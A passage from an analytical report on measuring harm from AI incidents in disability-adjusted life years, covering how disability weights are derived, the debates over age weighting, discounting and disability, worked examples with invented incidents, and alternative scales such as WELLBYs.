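Death counts still capture almost none of the harm from mental illness. *Trends in the prevalence and burden of mental disorders* sets the years of life lost to mental disorders at zero, and the Global Burden of Disease study classifies suicide as an injury. People with mental disorders die early, but mostly of physical diseases, and the statistics count their deaths under those diseases. Few 10- to 19-year-olds die of any cause, but mental disorders accounted for 15.2% of DALYs in that age group in 2021, according to *The global burden of mental and substance use disorders*.

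### Adding early deaths to time spent ill

The calculation has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

years lived with disability = cases × duration in years × disability weight

"Disability" here means any loss of health, however brief. The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) lists moderate depression at 0.396.

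Suppose a product leaves 10,000 people moderately depressed for one month. With a disability weight of 0.396 for moderate depression, they lose a combined 10,000 × 1/12 × 0.396 = 330 years of healthy life. One person who dies at 40 loses about 48 years, using a reference life table. Measured in healthy years lost, the month of depression therefore equals about seven deaths at 40, although the death count would be zero.

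The result is proportional to both the weight and the duration. The table shows the years lost by the same 10,000 people.

| Severity of depression | One week | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (weight 0.145) | 28 | 121 | 1,450 |
| Moderate (weight 0.396) | 76 | 330 | 3,960 |
| Severe (weight 0.658) | 126 | 548 | 6,580 |

The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest, so an incident report stating only that 10,000 users became depressed could describe less harm than one death or more harm than 130 deaths.

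The weights are uncertain. Salomon and colleagues give a range of 0.267 to 0.531 for moderate depression, which would put the month's loss between 223 and 443 years. *Estimation of Years Lived with Disability Using a Prevalence-Based Approach* uses weights from South Korea, which are much higher. At the Korean weight of 0.756, the loss would be 630 years, and even mild depression has a weight of 0.551.

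The 48 years also depend on which life expectancy is used. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain that the global study uses the longest remaining life expectancy recorded at each age in any country. A death at 40 therefore counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one. Many national studies use local life expectancy instead. In a country where 40-year-olds can expect to live 30 more years, the month of depression would then equal 11 deaths.

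### How surveys produce a disability weight

For the 1996 edition, a panel of ten health experts rated 483 conditions, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. After critics objected that such a small group should not decide for the world, researchers turned to the public. For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed 13,902 people in person or by telephone in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 more online.

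Each respondent read short, non-technical descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. The statistical model assumes that the more respondents disagree, the closer the two conditions are in severity. Conditions get the same score if respondents split evenly, scores one unit apart if 84% choose the same person, and scores about two units apart if 98% do. The researchers used nearly 380,000 such answers to rank 220 conditions and estimate the distances between them.

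These comparisons show how severe the conditions are relative to each other, but not relative to death. To link the two, the researchers asked some online respondents to compare a health programme that prevented deaths with one that prevented a non-fatal illness. If people thought that preventing 1,000 deaths did as much good as preventing 2,500 cases of a lifelong illness, the illness would have a weight of 1,000 ÷ 2,500, or 0.4. The researchers asked these questions about 30 conditions and used the answers to convert the scores for all 220 into weights.

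The comparison with death has a narrower basis than the comparisons between illnesses. It relies on questions about health programmes, which appeared in only one of the four versions of the online survey, and 93% of online respondents had higher education. The 2015 study added 30,660 people in four European countries, but their answers to these questions did not seem valid, so the researchers reused the earlier answers. The claim that a month of depression for 10,000 people equals seven deaths depends on this weaker part of the method.

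The answers were fairly consistent across countries. Each survey's results had a correlation of about 0.9 or more with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Individuals were less consistent. When 7,810 people saw the same pair twice, 71% gave the same answer, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce.

Small changes in how a condition is described can greatly change its weight. The weight for complete deafness rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after researchers added to the description that the person had difficulty communicating and relating to others. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 when the description mentioned incontinence. In the 2012 results, losing one arm had a weight of 0.130, while losing both arms, with treatment, had a weight of 0.044. With revised descriptions, the weights were 0.039 for losing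 one arm and 0.123 for losing both, each with treatment. Anyone describing a new condition, such as dependence on a chatbot, would have similar influence over how serious it appeared.

### Whose judgment, and of what?

Researchers who set the weights can ask doctors, patients or the public how serious each illness is. Doctors know many illnesses and can compare them. Patients know their own illness best, but many adapt to it and may rate it as less serious than others would. The public has a democratic claim to be asked, since the weights influence how governments spend public money. For the QALY, a related measure, many agencies have patients describe their condition on a standard questionnaire and use the public's preferences to determine how much each answer counts. This seems sensible because it uses patients' knowledge without asking them to compare their illness with ones they have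 never had.

Critics also doubt that one set of weights can suit everyone. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues surveyed a poor community in Cape Town because it was unclear whether the global weights represented such people's preferences (*Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, 2016). Blindness, for example, may be much harder to live with where there is little support.

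Defenders reply that the weights measure lost health, not lost wellbeing, and that health varies less with a person's circumstances, so the surveys ask who is "healthier". But this approach can give serious losses almost no weight. Infertility had a weight of 0.18 in the older estimates and about 0.01 in the 2012 study. A couple who cannot have children may be deeply unhappy, but few people would call them ill. Critics add that people from different countries may have given similar answers only because the question was so narrow.

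### Age weights and discounting

The original DALY, described in Murray's *Quantifying the burden of disease* (1994), also gave extra weight to years of adult life because children and old people depend on adults. A year lived at 25 counted as about 1.5 years, and a year at 5 or 70 as about 0.7. Murray also discounted future years by 3% a year, as economists do with money.

The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson rejected both age weighting and discounting in *Disability-adjusted life years: a critical review* (1997). They argued that a year of healthy life should count the same whoever lives it and whenever it occurs, and that measuring illness is a different task from deciding how to spend a health budget. One possible defense of age weights is that people who reach old age pass through every age, so the weights treat them equally over a whole life, but this defense does not cover a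 child who dies at five.

Discounting at 3% a year cuts the loss from a death at 40 from 48 years to about 25, but hardly changes the loss from a month of depression. The 10,000 cases in the depression example would then equal 13 deaths instead of seven.

The Global Burden of Disease study dropped both adjustments in its 2010 edition, and the WHO followed. Studies of which treatments to buy still discount future health, partly because discounting only the costs would make a health programme look like better value the longer a government postponed it. Since 2021 the WHO has advised analysts to show results both with and without discounting of health. That is a fair compromise for spending decisions, but an incident report has no budget to spread over time, so there is little reason to discount the harm it records.

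Even with age weights removed, a death at 80 counts for far fewer lost years than a death at 20, because less life remained. A safety regulator that used DALYs would therefore rank a robotaxi crash that killed an elderly pedestrian below one that killed a student. Crash reporting rules do not rank deaths this way.

### Does the measure devalue disabled people?

This objection has had the most political effect when raised against the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which dates from the early 1970s. The QALY counts healthy time gained rather than healthy time lost, with 1 for a year in full health and 0 for death. If a drug gives two people ten more years each, a person in full health gains 10 QALYs, but a person whose quality of life is rated 0.7 because of a disability gains 7. An insurer that paid a fixed sum per QALY would pay less to keep the disabled person alive.

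In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what to cover. A 2024 federal rule barred health providers that receive federal money from denying care based on measures that place a lower value on extending disabled people's lives.

The DALY can have the same effect when people use it to choose treatments. Saving the life of a 40-year-old with a treated spinal injury prevents the loss of 48 years but adds 48 years lived with a disability weight of 0.296, so the net benefit is about 34 years. Under the old weight of 0.047, it was about 46. Raising the weight strengthens the case for preventing the injury but lowers the measured value of saving the life of someone who has it.

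Turner and colleagues note that the weights describe states of health, not the worth of the people in them. Defenders can also point out that if a year with paralysis counted the same as a year without it, preventing paralysis would have no measured benefit. One alternative for choosing treatments is to value every added year of life equally, whatever the patient's health, and report the result beside the QALYs.

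The objection is weaker when DALYs are used to count harm that has already happened. If an AI system kills a disabled person of 40, the standard calculation records the full 48 years of life lost. The objection would be stronger if a regulator used DALYs to decide whose safety to improve.

### Twelve days each, or seven lives

A total in DALYs does not show how the loss is distributed among people. In the depression example, each of the 10,000 people loses about 12 days of healthy life. Seven deaths at 40 produce almost the same total, but each of those seven people loses the rest of their life. Mild short-sightedness has a weight of 0.003, so 16,000 people who had it for a year would together lose as much as one person who died at 40. Some people accept this as ordinary arithmetic, while others think no number of minor complaints can equal a death.

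A total also doesn't show whether the victims were rich or poor, or already ill. Turner and colleagues describe two remedies. Analysts can show how gains and losses fall across groups, or they can give extra weight to people with severe illness. Showing the distribution is easier to defend in an incident report, because readers don't have to accept someone else's view of fairness.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It sorts incidents by kind of harm and by the groups affected, and ranks the groups by severity. It then measures how concentrated each kind of harm is, using a variant of the Lorenz curve, a standard tool for studying income inequality. Because the method uses only a ranking of severity, it is practical with today's data but cannot estimate how much anyone lost.

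### Four AI incidents measured in DALYs

The four invented incidents from the start of this report show what the DALY adds. The five-level scale could not separate the first three.

| Invented incident | DALYs | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A. Car crash, 2 deaths | 96 | Both victims being 40 |
| B. Voice-cloning fraud, $25 million | 0 | Nobody becoming ill |
| C. Benefits error, 40,000 people | 0 to 100 | How many claimants develop an anxiety disorder |
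| D. Server intrusion | 0 | Nobody becoming ill |

The upper figure for C assumes that all 40,000 claimants have a mild anxiety disorder, with a weight of 0.030, for one month. That would make the error slightly worse than the crash. If one claimant in 20 had it, the loss would be 5 years. Ordinary worry about a missing payment is not a disorder, so a realistic figure is probably nearer the bottom of the range.

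The DALY is most useful for injuries. CSET's second taxonomy counts a lost limb and a scraped elbow as one injury each. In DALYs, someone who loses a leg, is treated and lives another 40 years loses about 1.6 years of healthy life. Someone with a small open wound that heals in two weeks loses about two hours.

The measure also corrects how the MIT scale treats large numbers of injuries, which may never rate above level 2 if nobody dies. Suppose a faulty system left 10,000 people with moderate, permanent brain damage, which has a disability weight of 0.231, and each lived for 40 more years. Together they would lose 92,400 years of healthy life, about as many as 1,900 people would lose by dying at age 40.

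### Harms that are not illnesses

The DALY counts a breach of privacy, an unfair rejection or a rigged election only if it makes somebody ill. In the hiring example, a minority group lost 400 places on shortlists because of the software. If 20 of those applicants became moderately depressed for three months, the incident would count as 2 DALYs. That figure measures their depression, not the discrimination, and would be lower if the victims were unusually resilient. It would probably be zero for applicants who never learned why they were rejected.

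The same applies to the millions of sexualised images that Grok made. An estimate could include women who developed anxiety or depression, but not those who were humiliated without becoming ill. Damage to an election adds no disability-adjusted life years unless it leads to violence.

The DALY leaves out loss of control because it measures only harm that has occurred. The Hugging Face breach mattered mainly as a warning, so it scores zero. An analyst could multiply the probability of a future disaster by the DALYs it would cause, but that requires the same guesses about probability that companies have avoided publishing in their safety frameworks.

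### The missing comparison

Even for harm to health, a DALY estimate needs facts that incident reports rarely contain: the victims' ages, their diagnoses, how long they were ill, and how they would have fared without the AI system. The last is the hardest to establish, and it is also missing from OpenAI's figures on distressed users.

Epidemiologists deal with this by estimating the share of an illness that a risk factor causes. If a fraction *p* of people are exposed to the risk and are *R* times as likely to become ill because of it, the share is:

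*p*(*R* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

Suppose a tenth of adults use chatbots heavily, and heavy use makes them 1.2 times as likely to be depressed. Chatbots would then cause about 2% of depression. In a country where a million adults are moderately depressed at any time, that share would account for about 7,800 years of healthy life lost each year.

This calculation doesn't depend on identifying an incident. Since 2010 the Global Burden of Disease study has preferred to count the people who are ill at a given time, so nobody has to establish when each illness began. The method therefore suits ongoing conditions, which incident databases handle badly. The 1.2 is difficult to establish because depressed people may turn to chatbots because of their depression, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. News reports can't resolve this, though a randomised trial could help.

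The calculation also needs a denominator, in this case the number of users. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that the lack of denominators threatens to undermine the new reporting laws. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes using public data to estimate harm and exposure separately and comparing two periods, but the comparison would not show what would have happened to the same people without the AI system.

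### Attempts at a common scale for AI harm

No one appears to have published a proposal to measure AI incidents in DALYs, though some work on AI harm addresses parts of the problem. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) starts from a formal definition of harm to one person and examines how to combine its severity with its probability, and how to total it over many people. This could help in choosing between decisions, but the paper does not supply weights for particular harms.

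*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) comes closest to a common scale. It defines six levels of severity by the number of deaths, then gives each level equivalents in other harms, including financial damage and lost jobs. It uses verbal descriptions for environmental harm, geopolitical harm and social disruption. The scale therefore includes harms that the DALY leaves out. But the upper limits of its levels come from a mathematical sequence chosen to give practical sizes, not from the judgments of tens of thousands of people, as disability weights do. An agency that used the scale to set priorities would have to explain why a given number of lost jobs was as bad as a death.

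Surveys might rank AI harms by severity, as they have ranked illnesses. Researchers could describe two people, one whose intimate pictures a chatbot faked and one whom software wrongly refused a loan, and ask many respondents who was harmed more. Respondents would probably agree less than in the illness surveys, because people in different countries differ more about privacy and fairness than about who is healthier.

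Another candidate is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which Turner and colleagues mention as a broader alternative to the QALY. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. If 10,000 victims of faked images each lost two points for six months, the total would be 10,000 WELLBYs, whether or not any of them became ill. No one appears to have proposed using it for AI incidents either, and measuring it would require surveying victims and similar people who were not harmed. It would still miss a theft of personal data that the owner never noticed.
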